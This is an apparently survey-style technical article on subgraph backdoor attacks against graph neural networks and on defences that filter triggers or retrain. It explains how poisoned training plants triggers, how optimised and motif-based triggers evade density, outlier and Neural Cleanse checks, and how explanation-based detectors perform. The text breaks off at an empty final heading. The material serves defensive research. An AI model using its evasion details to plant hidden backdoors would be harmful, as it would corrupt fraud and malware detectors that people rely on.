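# Defending graph neural networks against subgraph backdoors by filtering triggers and retraining

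## How a subgraph backdoor works and what a defender can see

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data structured as a graph, such as atoms joined by bonds, accounts joined by payments or users who follow one another. It classifies whole graphs, single nodes or edges by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. Engineers use GNNs to detect fraud and malware, so an attacker can benefit from making them give wrong answers. To plant a backdoor, the attacker tampers with training so that the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but outputs a label the attacker has chosen (the target label) whenever the input contains a particular small subgraph (the trigger).

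One family of defences assumes that triggers differ statistically from the natural parts of a graph. The defender can then filter an input by deleting suspicious nodes or edges before the model classifies it. Alternatively, in trigger-aware retraining, the defender trains the model further, using identified or reconstructed trigger features, until those features no longer change its output.

### From node features to a label

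A graph $G$ has nodes, edges between them and, usually, a feature vector for each node: a list of numbers that might encode an atom's type or simply the node's degree, its number of edges. Each layer of a GNN carries out one round of neighbour aggregation. In the notation of the survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* by Yang, Li and Li (2024), the round is

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(W^{(l)} \cdot \phi\left(h_v^{(l)}, \{h_u^{(l)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)\right)$$

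Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the vector for node $v$ after $l$ rounds, starting from its raw features, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. The function $\phi$ aggregates vectors, for instance by taking their mean, $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function. If we ignore $W$ and $\sigma$ and take the mean over a node and its neighbours, a node with feature 0 whose three neighbours have features 0, 0 and 8 moves to 2 after one round, entirely because of the neighbour with feature 8. A second round carries the effect one hop further. In a network with $K$ layers, a node can therefore influence only nodes within $K$ hops. *Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) uses this limit to bound how far a trigger can reach.

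Pan and Chen (2026), in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, work out what a trigger does to a node's vector in a simplified network without $W$ and $\sigma$. Let $\pi_{vu}$ be the weight with which node $u$'s features $x_u$ arrive at node $v$ after all rounds, and let a prime mark the same quantity once the trigger is in place. The vector of node $v$ then shifts by

$$\Delta h_v = \sum_u (\pi'_{vu} - \pi_{vu})\,x_u + \sum_u \pi'_{vu}\,\Delta x_u$$

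Rewiring edges changes the weights and acts through the left-hand sum. Overwriting features acts through the right-hand sum, so a defender who inspects only the edges can miss a trigger made of features. Pan and Chen also show that a small shift makes the target label more likely only if it points in the direction that the classifier's weights define for the target class. The attacker uses poisoned training to align the trigger's shift with those weights.

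After the last round, the next step depends on the task. In graph classification, the network pools all the node vectors into one, a step called the readout, and assigns a single label to the whole graph. The data are many small graphs. For example, one set of molecules that Xi and colleagues use, labelled for toxicity, has 10,315 graphs averaging 18.67 nodes each. In node classification, the network skips pooling and labels each node from its own vector. The data are typically one large graph, such as the network of 12,539 Facebook pages in the same experiments. The same subject matter can be used for either task. Xi and colleagues treat Bitcoin transactions as one graph of 5,664 nodes, whereas Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, cut out a small graph around each of 658 transactions and classify those graphs.

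Defences often fail to carry over between graph-level and node-level prediction. When the task is to label a small graph, the trigger can make up a sizeable part of the input, and the defender can delete nodes freely as long as the rest still supports the right label. A crude rule, such as splitting the nodes into two groups and dropping the smaller, might work there. On a network of 12,539 nodes with a three-node trigger attached to one of them, the same rule could delete thousands of clean nodes, each of which needs its own label. The node-level defender has to find both the trigger nodes and the victims they attach to. For this reason, *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) leaves graph-level defences out of its comparison. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) describes existing attacks as also specific to either node-level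 or graph-level prediction.

### Planting and activating the backdoor

An attacker might rewire 5 nodes in a 30-node graph and give them new features. That graph size is realistic, since graphs in NCI1, a standard collection of 4,110 chemical compounds, average 29.9 nodes and 32.3 edges, according to *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025).

The first of the attack's three steps is to alter the training data. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the attacker picks as many nodes as the trigger has, uniformly at random, and replaces the connections among them with the trigger's. Five nodes form 10 pairs, and at the default trigger density of 0.8, about eight of those pairs have an edge. In a 30-node graph, the edges from the five nodes to the other 25 stay the same, so the attacker changes at most 10 of the graph's 435 node pairs. But five randomly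 chosen nodes in an average NCI1 graph have less than one edge among them, and the trigger raises that to about eight. The attacker then changes the graph's label to the target label. By default, the attacker does all this to 5% of the training graphs, which is about 49 of 987 for the Twitter data in these experiments, where the task is to spot fake accounts.

The model can then be trained in the ordinary way. The poisoned graphs have little in common except the trigger and the label, so training lowers the error on them by teaching the model to associate the trigger with that label. The other 95% of the data is clean, which keeps performance on graphs without the trigger roughly the same. The attacker does not need to know which GNN architecture the victim uses.

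Activation happens after deployment. The attacker inserts the trigger into a new graph, perhaps one built around their own account, and submits it. Write $f$ for the trained model, $G \oplus \Delta$ for graph $G$ with trigger $\Delta$ inserted, $y_t$ for the target label and $y$ for the true one. A successful backdoor satisfies two conditions:

$$f(G \oplus \Delta) = y_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(G) = y$$

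Requiring the backdoored model to label every clean graph correctly is unrealistic, because no model does. Xi and colleagues instead require it to agree with the original clean model on graphs without a trigger. This is closer to what stealth requires, since a victim who checks accuracy before deployment will notice only a drop.

Xi and colleagues' attacker instead modifies the parameters of a pre-trained GNN and offers the model for reuse, and the victim adds a classifier on top. The two conditions stay the same, but the victim never receives a poisoned dataset to inspect.

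### Measuring success against an unpoisoned model

Two numbers correspond to the two conditions. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trigger-carrying test inputs that the model assigns to the target label. Over $m$ test graphs,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[f(G_i \oplus \Delta) = y_t\right]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues count only graphs whose true label is not the target label, since for the rest the "attack" would succeed whenever the model was right. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model classifies correctly. On the Bitcoin data, clean accuracy was 0.73 for a model trained on clean graphs and 0.70 for the backdoored one. For node classification, *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) and *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*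 both hold out a fifth of the nodes, measure ASR on half of them with triggers attached, and measure clean accuracy on the other half.

Even an unpoisoned model gives the target label to some triggered graphs, so an ASR of 78% does not mean that the backdoor worked on 78% of inputs, and a perfect defence would not bring the ASR to zero. Zhang and colleagues separated the effects by inserting the trigger into the training graphs, the test graphs, both or neither. The table gives the share of test graphs from outside the target class that received the target label.

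| Trigger inserted into | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 19% | 25% |
| Training graphs only | 45% | 28% | 37% |
| Test graphs only (unpoisoned model) | 51% | 24% | 52% |
| Both (the full attack) | 78% | 82% | 75% |

On Bitcoin, the unpoisoned model classifies 40% of illicit transactions as legitimate because it is not very accurate. Inserting the trigger raises this model's rate to 51%, since rewiring damages the evidence it relies on. Only the remaining 27 percentage points of the ASR have to be explained by a backdoor, compared with 58 on Twitter, although the two overall ASRs are nearly equal. On COLLAB, a set of scientific collaboration networks with three classes, the damage alone raises the rate from 25% to 52%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to err towards the target class because that class has the most training graphs.

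Smaller triggers and other models give lower baselines. *GraphProt* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested five-node triggers on six datasets with a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common type of GNN. Depending on the dataset, the unpoisoned GCN assigned the target label to 2.5% to 9.3% of graphs with randomly generated triggers, and to 9.4% to 21.4% of graphs with triggers that the attacker had optimised. On NCI1, the closest match to the 30-node example, the optimised attack had an ASR of 99.5%, against a baseline of 9.4%. On COLLAB, the baseline for random triggers was 8.1%, whereas Zhang and colleagues had measured 52% with a trigger of about 15 nodes and a different type of GNN. A baseline from one experiment therefore can't be used in another, even for the same dataset and the same style of attack.

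A defended model can also have a lower ASR than the baseline. On AIDS, another set of molecules, one version of GraphProt reduced the ASR to 5.8%, compared with 16.5% for the unpoisoned GCN. The GraphProt paper attributes such cases to the optimised trigger, which can mislead even a model without a backdoor. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the unpoisoned model, which classified the graph with the trigger still in it, whereas the defence removed nodes first. Running the unpoisoned model behind the same filter would separate the two effects.

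Research on backdoors in code models offers a stricter convention. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) reports the ASR of a model trained without poisoning next to each attack and excludes from its ranking any result that does not exceed that baseline by more than its standard deviation. On Zhang and colleagues' Bitcoin data, a graph defence that cut ASR from 78% to 50% would have removed the backdoor's entire effect, although the reduction would look mediocre without the baseline for comparison.

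### What the defender holds

*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, records separately what a defender knows, can access and can change. Access matters most for filtering and retraining, and three kinds of access come up repeatedly.

A defender may hold the poisoned training data and train the model themselves. In *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* and in Pan and Chen's work, the defender has the poisoned graph but does not know which nodes are poisoned or what the target label is. They can filter out suspicious parts of the graph before training, train a fresh model on what remains, and filter test inputs. Unlike a defender without the training data, they can also see many copies or variants of the trigger, each with the label the attacker gave it. There may still be few poisoned nodes. In *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, the attacker poisons 10 nodes of Cora, a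 small citation network, and 565 of the much larger OGB-arxiv.

Someone who downloads a pre-trained GNN, or pays a contractor to build one, has the model and perhaps some clean data. They can read the parameters and continue training. They can also filter test inputs, using the clean data to learn what normal scores look like. Jiang and Li's *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability* (2022), for example, uses a small validation set to set the boundary between clean and malicious inputs. Retraining is harder to target at the trigger, because the defender has no example of it until an attacker uses it. They must either reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour or collect suspicious pieces from incoming graphs. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data can't be relied on to remove the backdoor. In the main graph-classification experiments of Xi and colleagues,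 the victim fine-tuned both the GNN and the classifier, and the attack still succeeded on at least 91.4% of triggered graphs.

The weakest defender is a customer who reaches the model only through an online service. They hold the test inputs and can send a limited number of queries, as in GraphProt. They cannot retrain the model, but they can still filter inputs, and they can query the model on several altered versions of the same graph and compare the answers. Researchers call a defence for this position black-box, though usage varies. The survey by Yang and colleagues applies the word to defenders who rely "primarily" on inputs and outputs, which could include defenders with more access than GraphProt assumes. A strictly black-box defender also has no clean reference set, so in the 30-node graph they have to judge the five altered nodes against the other 25.

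## The first subgraph triggers and why they stood out, 2020 to 2022

Whether a defender can pick five altered nodes out of 30 depends on how the attacker designed the trigger. Two groups developed the first subgraph triggers at about the same time. Zhang and colleagues generated theirs at random, while Xi and colleagues trained a neural network to generate one for each input. Both attacks became stronger as the trigger differed more from the clean data, and defenders could look for that difference.

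### A dense patch of random edges

Zhang and colleagues' attack, which later papers call SBA, replaces the connections among randomly chosen nodes with a pattern. They generate the pattern with the Erdős–Rényi model, which joins each pair of trigger nodes independently with a fixed probability (0.8 by default). Joining every pair would be simpler, but a defender could search for complete subgraphs. The trigger has a fifth as many nodes as the average graph in the dataset. The table describes this default attack and a first attempt to filter it out by finding and deleting the densest part of each graph.

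| | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of graphs | 658 | 1,481 | 5,000 |
| Average nodes per graph | 11.5 | 63.1 | 73.5 |
| Average density of clean graphs | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Nodes in the trigger | 3 | 13 | 15 |
| Clean accuracy, unpoisoned model | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Clean accuracy, backdoored model | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| ASR | 78% | 82% | 75% |
| Triggers found by dense-subgraph search | 13% | 5% | 2% |
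| Clean accuracy after deletion | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| ASR after deletion | 71% | 77% | 74% |

The backdoor can work even when the trigger pattern varies between graphs. When Zhang and colleagues drew a new random trigger for every graph, keeping only the size and density fixed, the ASR on Twitter was 81%, against 82% for a single fixed trigger. They suspect that the random patterns are similar enough for the model to treat them alike. Density probably matters a good deal, because the only node feature in these experiments is the node's degree, and a dense trigger raises the degrees of its nodes.

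The attack weakens as the trigger looks more like the clean graphs. Zhang and colleagues compared Erdős–Rényi triggers with triggers from two models that imitate natural networks. One model starts from a ring of neighbours and rewires some edges at random, and the other adds nodes one at a time and tends to link them to nodes that already have many edges. At the same density, triggers from both models gave lower ASRs than the Erdős–Rényi triggers. Zhang and colleagues also thinned out the Twitter graphs and used a trigger of density 0.3. The ASR mostly fell as the clean graphs got denser, but it also dipped where their density matched the trigger's.

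Trigger placement had the largest effect. On Twitter, putting the trigger on the most densely connected nodes cut the ASR from 82% to 28%. An unpoisoned model already gives the target label to 24% of Twitter graphs with a randomly placed trigger, so the backdoor accounted for little of that 28%. This is probably because adding a dense trigger to an already dense region changes little. On Bitcoin and COLLAB, placement made almost no difference.

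The dense-subgraph search failed even though Zhang and colleagues gave the search the number of nodes in the trigger. A trigger can be denser than the average part of a graph without being the densest part. Someone's Twitter contacts, for example, may include a group of friends who all follow one another, and the search will find that group first. Deleting such groups lowered clean accuracy by 11 to 17 percentage points and left most triggers in place. A filter needs a measure on which the trigger is more extreme than nearly all natural subgraphs, and density did not meet that requirement in these graphs.

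### Triggers fitted to each graph

Xi and colleagues' Graph Trojaning Attack (GTA) produces a different trigger for each input. An attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, first turns the nodes that the trigger will replace into vectors. GTA then joins two trigger nodes if a learned transformation of their vectors gives a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and a second learned function sets each node's new features. GTA places the trigger by searching for the part of the graph that it can convert with the fewest edge changes.

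The trigger and the model depend on each other, since the best trigger for one set of model parameters may be poor for another. Xi and colleagues write this as a two-level optimisation over the trigger $g_t$ and the parameters $\theta$:

$$g_t^* = \arg\min_{g_t}\ \ell_{\text{atk}}\big(\theta^*(g_t),\, g_t\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(g_t) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \ell_{\text{ret}}(\theta,\, g_t)$$

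The attack loss $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ is small when graphs with triggers get vectors close to those of real target-class graphs. The retention loss $\ell_{\text{ret}}$ is small when the backdoored model gives clean graphs nearly the same vectors as the original model. Retraining the model after every change to the trigger would take too long, so the attack alternates small steps on the two losses. Neither loss penalises a trigger for having features unlike those of clean nodes.

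The table gives Xi and colleagues' main results for an attacker with 1% of the data in the graph-level tasks. Triggers had three nodes in graph-level tasks and six in node-level tasks. The middle column shows a comparison attack that optimises one trigger and uses it on every input.

| Task | ASR, one shared trigger | ASR, GTA | Clean accuracy lost to GTA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint shapes | 87.2% | 100% | 0.9 |
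| Windows malware | 94.4% | 100% | 0.0 |
| Active compounds (AIDS) | 95.5% | 98.0% | 1.4 |
| Toxic compounds | 85.5% | 99.8% | 0.4 |
| Bitcoin transactions (nodes) | 68.6% | 89.7% | 0.9 |
| Facebook pages (nodes) | 59.6% | 69.1% | 2.4 |

GTA is nearly undetectable from whole-graph statistics. In the graph-level tasks, it changed a graph's average degree by less than 0.01. This is weak evidence of stealth, because the malware graphs average 606 nodes, and three altered nodes can hardly change the average, however unusual they are.

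Fitting the trigger to each graph does help the attacker evade one kind of defence. Xi and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse, a method from image classification that finds the smallest change needed to push inputs into each class. If one class requires an unusually small change, the defender suspects a backdoor. The size of the change clearly differed between the two classes for models with a shared trigger, but for GTA the sizes looked much like those for an unpoisoned model, perhaps because each graph had its own shortcut to the target class. A defender trying to reconstruct a single trigger from the model's behaviour may therefore find none.

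### Features that are easy to learn are easy to spot

GTA's triggers are easy to spot by examining individual nodes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, attached three-node triggers to 40 nodes of PubMed, a citation network, and trained an autoencoder on the poisoned graph. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it, and it rebuilds common kinds of node well but unusual ones badly. Discarding the 3% of nodes with the largest reconstruction errors reduced GTA's ASR from 86.6% to 0%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 85%.

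Zhang, Lin and colleagues attribute the result to the victim model learning to associate outlying feature vectors with the target label more easily than ordinary ones. A generator trained only for attack success therefore drifts towards outliers. *Graph Backdoor* contains evidence of the same pressure. On Bitcoin, GTA's ASR rose by 15% when the attacker could change 50% of each node's features instead of 1%. Xi and colleagues also suggest that the attack did worse on Facebook because all the features are binary, which leaves less room to alter them. On the citation network Cora, *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) found that almost all of GTA's trigger nodes had collapsed onto a single feature vector.

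The outlier filter, however, barely affected SBA in the PubMed experiment. In this version of the attack, trigger features follow the mean and spread of the clean ones. Filtering lowered the ASRs of two variants from 30.4% and 32.0% to 29.6% and 31.7%, but those rates were already low before filtering. Ordinary-looking features also weakened the attack on the larger OGB-arxiv network. With 80 poisoned nodes, *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* reports an ASR of 37.4% for GTA and under 0.1% for both SBA variants.

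A node can have plausible features and still be unlike its neighbours. Linked papers in a citation network tend to cover similar subjects, but a randomly made trigger node is unrelated to the paper it attaches to. On OGB-arxiv, with 2,400 poisoned nodes, the same study tested a filter that removes the 10% of edges whose endpoints have the least similar features. The filter reduced GTA's ASR from 94.8% to 1.4%, and the SBA variants' ASRs from 61.0% to 8.9% and from 70.8% to 31.2%. Clean accuracy dropped by about one percentage point.

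These two experiments probably overstate how visible the original attacks were. Both attach newly created nodes to a victim, so every feature of the trigger is artificial. Zhang and colleagues' graph-level attack instead uses nodes already in the graph and changes only their connections. To get triggers past such filters, an attacker must give up the features that are easiest to learn, and from 2023 onwards attackers looked for ways to do that without weakening the attack.

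### Rare patterns make stronger triggers

The link between rarity and strength also holds for structure alone. In *Motif-Backdoor*, Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2022) counted how often each of the eight connected patterns of three or four nodes appears in four graph-classification datasets, then used each pattern as a trigger. Researchers call the patterns that recur unusually often in a network its motifs. The triangle and four of the six four-node patterns never appeared in the NCI1 molecules, and all five gave higher ASRs than the three patterns that did appear.

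A rare trigger predicts the target label more reliably than a common one. Suppose a training set has 1,000 graphs and the attacker poisons 50 of them. If the pattern never occurs naturally, every graph that contains it carries the target label. If it also occurs in 200 clean graphs, half of them from the target class, then only 150 of the 250 graphs with the pattern, or 60%, carry that label. A rare trigger also preserves accuracy on clean graphs, because the backdoor can misfire only on those that contain the trigger.

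The defender can use the same counts. In the first case, a pattern that clean data never contains turns up in 50 graphs, all with one label, while in the second, a common pattern becomes only a little more common. A rarer trigger therefore makes the backdoor more reliable but also easier to notice. With molecules, a defender might not need to count, because a pattern may be missing from the data when chemistry forbids it. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that many triggers designed purely as graph edits fail the validity checks that chemical software runs before training.

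Choosing the pattern well raises the attack success rate (ASR) about as much as training a generator. Zheng and colleagues compared the attacks on three types of GNN, with triggers of at most four nodes and 10% of the training graphs poisoned. Averaged over all datasets and models, SBA reached an ASR of about 56% and GTA about 76%. A trigger chosen from the pattern counts but placed at random, as in SBA, reached about 77%. The full Motif-Backdoor attack, which also searches for the best position, reached 84%. The counts are also easy to obtain, since 5% of a dataset gave similar results to the whole dataset.

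Common patterns can also make strong triggers. On DBLP_v1, a set of publication graphs, the best trigger for one model was a common pattern with an ASR of 67.46%. It occurred an average of 33.03 times in target-class graphs and 9.34 times in the others, so the attacker was adding more of a pattern that was already valid evidence for the target class. A filter for rare structure would miss such a trigger. Yang and colleagues argue more generally, in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, that an effective trigger needs either a distinctive pattern or a few nodes with abnormally high influence on the victim.

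### Voting over random subsamples

The main defence in the first two papers was randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the most frequent label. It does not look for unusual structure. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the defender makes 100 copies of a graph. For each copy, the defender keeps the status (connected or not) of a random 10% of the node pairs, treats the rest as unconnected and recalculates the node degrees.

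An ordinary GNN performs poorly on graphs this sparse. On Twitter, voting with the unmodified backdoored model gave a clean accuracy of 0.43 and an ASR of 97%, which is worse than no defence. Zhang and colleagues then trained the model on subsampled graphs as well, which brought accuracy back to 0.69 and the ASR down to 35%. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the reduction as 39 percentage points, which would leave the ASR at 43%.) A black-box defender cannot use the retrained version.

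Voting also allows a guarantee, or certificate, that no trigger up to a certain size can change the result. Let $s$ be the number of node pairs in the graph and $z$ the number kept in each copy. A trigger of $T$ nodes can change at most $R = T(T-1)/2$ pairs. Copies that contain none of those pairs are the same with or without the trigger, so they keep their labels. In the worst case, all the other copies switch. The winning label still has a majority if

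$$\binom{s-R}{z} \Big/ \binom{s}{z} \; > \; 1.5 - \underline{p}$$

where the left-hand side is the share of copies that miss the trigger and $\underline{p}$ is a statistical lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote. In a 30-node graph, $s$ is 435 and $z$ is 44. A five-node trigger can change 10 pairs, and only 34% of copies miss all of them. The right-hand side is never below 0.5, so even a unanimous vote would not give a certificate. With Zhang and colleagues' settings, certificates stop at three nodes for a graph of any size.

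The 13-node trigger on Twitter was far outside this range, but the defence still reduced its ASR. The trigger's nodes form 78 pairs, and each copy contains about eight of those pairs, which was often too few to activate the backdoor. When the trigger had 30% as many nodes as the average graph, the defence reduced ASR by less than one percentage point. Keeping more pairs in each copy improved clean accuracy but also preserved more of the trigger.

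Xi and colleagues found the same trade-off with a version that removes nodes and blanks out features. On a model for toxic compounds, heavier subsampling lowered GTA's ASR but further reduced clean accuracy, and they concluded that the defence might not be viable. Small triggers are hard to remove by random deletion. If the defender deletes 20% of the nodes, all three trigger nodes survive in about half of the copies, and deleting more destroys the molecule along with the trigger.

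Zheng and colleagues tried a more selective filter on Motif-Backdoor, dropping the 10% of edges whose endpoints were least similar. The ASR fell by only 4.17% on average, whereas similar pruning almost entirely defeated GTA on OGB-arxiv. Motif-Backdoor changes only the links between existing nodes, so it adds no artificial features that the filter could detect. Removing a link may not disable the trigger either, because similar shapes can also activate the backdoor. On AIDS, a model that had learned a triangle as its trigger gave the target label to 84.13% of graphs with a triangle and 84.63% of graphs with a four-node loop.

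## Finding triggers with explanation tools, 2022 to 2024

An attacker can disguise a trigger's density and unusual features, but the trigger must still change the model's prediction. In 2022, researchers began to search for triggers using existing tools for explaining GNN predictions, which identify the parts of an input that a prediction depends on.

### What an explanation method returns

An explanation method takes a trained model and one of its predictions, and returns the small subgraph that most influences that prediction. Some methods also return the most influential node features. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, give each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and look for weights that keep the original prediction likely. Let $A$ be the graph's adjacency matrix, with a 1 for each pair of connected nodes and a 0 for every other pair, let $X$ be the node features and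 let $y$ be the predicted class. The core of the method is to solve

$$\min_M \; -\log P\big(y \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\big)$$

where $M$ is a matrix of adjustable numbers, $\sigma$ squeezes each of them into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. Extra penalties push most weights towards 0 and the rest towards 1. Gradient descent finds $M$, and the edges with weights above a cutoff form the explanation.

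Integrated gradients and SubgraphX also matter for backdoor defence. Integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to an edge as the edge's weight rises from 0 to 1. SubgraphX uses Shapley values from game theory to score whole subgraphs by their average contribution to the prediction.

Two measures test whether an explanation is any good. Let $m$ mark the edges in the explanation, so that $G^{m}$ is the graph with only those edges and $G^{1-m}$ is the graph without them. If $f(G)_y$ is the probability that the model gives to class $y$, then for a single graph

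$$\text{Fidelity} = f(G)_y - f(G^{1-m})_y \qquad\qquad \text{Infidelity} = f(G)_y - f(G^{m})_y$$

Fidelity is the drop in probability after deleting the explanation, and infidelity is the drop after deleting everything else. A good explanation has high fidelity and low infidelity. Suppose a model gives the target label a probability of 0.95 on a triggered graph, 0.10 without the trigger and 0.93 on the trigger alone. The trigger has a fidelity of 0.85 and an infidelity of 0.02. In a clean graph with evidence spread over many edges, the same three probabilities might be 0.90, 0.65 and 0.70, for a fidelity of 0.25 and an infidelity of 0.20.

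### Scoring test graphs against clean ones

Jiang and Li's *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability* turns this difference into a filter for test inputs. They subtract infidelity from fidelity to get an explainability score (ES). The original probability cancels out:

$$\text{ES} = f(G^{m})_y - f(G^{1-m})_y$$

The score therefore compares the model's confidence on the explanation alone with its confidence on the rest of the graph. In the example above, the score is 0.83 for the triggered graph and 0.05 for the clean one.

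The defender first computes the ES of every graph in a small, trusted clean set and uses the highest value as the threshold. When a test graph reaches the threshold, the defender deletes its most influential edges and classifies what is left. False alarms should be rare, because a new clean graph has about a 2% chance of outscoring 50 others from the same source. But a single clean graph with an unusually high score raises the threshold for every later input.

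The defender also has to decide how many edges to delete without knowing the size of the trigger. Jiang and Li estimate this from the spread of the importance scores, since a smaller trigger concentrates importance on fewer edges. They divide the standard deviation of the scores by the mean, limit the result to between 0 and 1, and use it as the share of edges to keep. In a graph with 40 edges, a value of 0.8 means deleting eight, which is about the number in the five-node trigger from the 30-node example.

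Jiang and Li tested the filter with two types of GNN on AIDS, Bitcoin and MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. Their explanation method was integrated gradients. They describe the attack only by trigger size, trigger density and the share of graphs poisoned, which are the settings of Zhang and colleagues' random attack. On MUTAG, with triggers a fifth the size of the average graph and 5% of the training graphs poisoned, the filter cut ASR from 77% to 5%, and in some other settings ASR fell to zero. Clean accuracy on AIDS dropped by four percentage points. Jiang and Li argue that a wrongly flagged clean graph usually keeps its label because the remaining edges still support it.

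Most of the triggered graphs the filter missed were sparse. In a sparse graph, nearly every edge matters to the prediction, so the trigger's edges stand out less and deleting them does more damage. The trigger's influence also depends on the model. In a network with 4,611 parameters, the attack success rate was still low when clean accuracy peaked, while in one with 27,973 parameters the two peaked almost together.

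The same idea can expose triggers that look ordinary. *E-SAGE* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to node classification without the clean set. The method scores the edges around a node by importance and cuts the top edge if its score exceeds a cutoff, which falls from about 0.8 for nodes with few edges to 0.45 for nodes with many. It repeats this until no edge exceeds the cutoff or about a quarter of the node's edges are gone. Repetition is necessary because one strong edge can make others seem unimportant, so a single cut could miss some triggers when an attacker attaches several.

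Yuan and colleagues tested E-SAGE against UGBA, the attack from *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, which makes trigger nodes similar to the nodes they attach to. On Flickr, a network of 89,250 nodes, E-SAGE reduced UGBA's attack success rate (ASR) from 97.6% to 0.07%, while removing edges between dissimilar nodes left it at 97.7%. On the much smaller Cora, E-SAGE reduced ASR from 80.1% to 6.1%. It also lowered the accuracy of an unpoisoned model on Cora from 82.9% to 77.7%, probably because many nodes there have so few edges that losing even one can hurt classification.

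### Searching the training set for suspiciously easy graphs

A defender with the training data can search it for poisoned graphs. In image classification, the training loss falls faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones, so a defender can flag the examples with the lowest loss early in training. Guan, Du and Liu (2023) found in *XGBD* that this works poorly on graphs. They poisoned 10% of the training graphs and picked out the 10% with the lowest loss after one round of training. Only 29% of the graphs they picked were poisoned on AIDS, and 38% on ENZYMES, a set of 600 protein structures. They suspect that the structure of a subgraph is harder to learn than a patch of pixels.

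XGBD instead measures the loss on an explanation. The defender trains a helper model on the poisoned data and uses SubgraphX to extract a small explanatory subgraph from each training graph. The defender then adds the subgraph's immediate neighbours, in case the explanation missed part of a trigger, and runs the helper model on the enlarged subgraph. If the loss is at most 0.00001, the defender flags the graph. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the graph's training label, so this threshold requires a probability of at least 99.999% from the enlarged subgraph alone.

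A simple trigger passes this test because it appears with the same label in every poisoned graph. The helper model can fit all those graphs by learning only the trigger, so cutting a poisoned graph down to its trigger leaves the loss almost unchanged. Clean graphs of the same class differ from one another, so the model has to combine several pieces of evidence, and a small fragment usually lacks some of it. In one of Guan and colleagues' experiments, every poisoned fragment had a loss below 0.005, while over 99% of clean fragments had a loss above that.

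To widen the gap in loss between clean and poisoned graphs, the helper model minimises $(\ell - \gamma)^2$, with $\gamma = 0.5$, instead of the ordinary loss $\ell$. This holds most clean graphs near a loss of 0.5, or about 61% confidence in the right label. Guan and colleagues report that poisoned graphs reach much lower losses because they are easier to learn. The formula doesn't explain this, since it also penalises a loss of zero.

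Guan and colleagues report detection accuracy, but when 10% of the graphs are poisoned, a detector that flags nothing is 90% accurate. The area under the curve (AUC) is more informative. It is the chance that a random poisoned graph gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table compares XGBD with Anti-Backdoor Learning, which uses only the training loss, and with Jiang and Li's score. The "important nodes" attack puts a random trigger on the nodes that an explanation method ranks highest.

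| Dataset | Attack | AUC, loss only | AUC, Jiang and Li | AUC, XGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | SBA | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| MUTAG | Important nodes | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| MUTAG | GTA | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| AIDS | SBA | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| AIDS | Important nodes | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| AIDS | GTA | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| ENZYMES | SBA | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| ENZYMES | Important nodes | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
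| ENZYMES | GTA | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

XGBD did better than the loss-only method on MUTAG and ENZYMES but not on AIDS. When Guan and colleagues added XGBD's parts one at a time, the explanation step raised AUC from 0.81 to 0.92. Adding neighbours and changing the training objective then raised it only slightly, to 0.94.

The cap on explanation size may also have made the search easier. It was 4 nodes for the two molecule datasets and 6 for ENZYMES, close to the average trigger sizes of about 3.6, 3.1 and 6.5 nodes. A real defender would not know the trigger sizes. The choice of cap may not be critical, though, since detection on MUTAG stayed strong for triggers from 15% to 40% of the graph's size.

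Jiang and Li's score did little better than chance in several rows of the comparison, although they had reported a large fall in attack success rate. The comparison used GNNExplainer, whereas Jiang and Li had used integrated gradients. The difference could matter, because the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) found GNNExplainer barely better than random selection on several graph-classification tasks. But XGBD performed almost as well when Guan and colleagues ran it with GNNExplainer, so a weak explanation method is probably not the whole reason for the poor results.

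### Combining seven measurements

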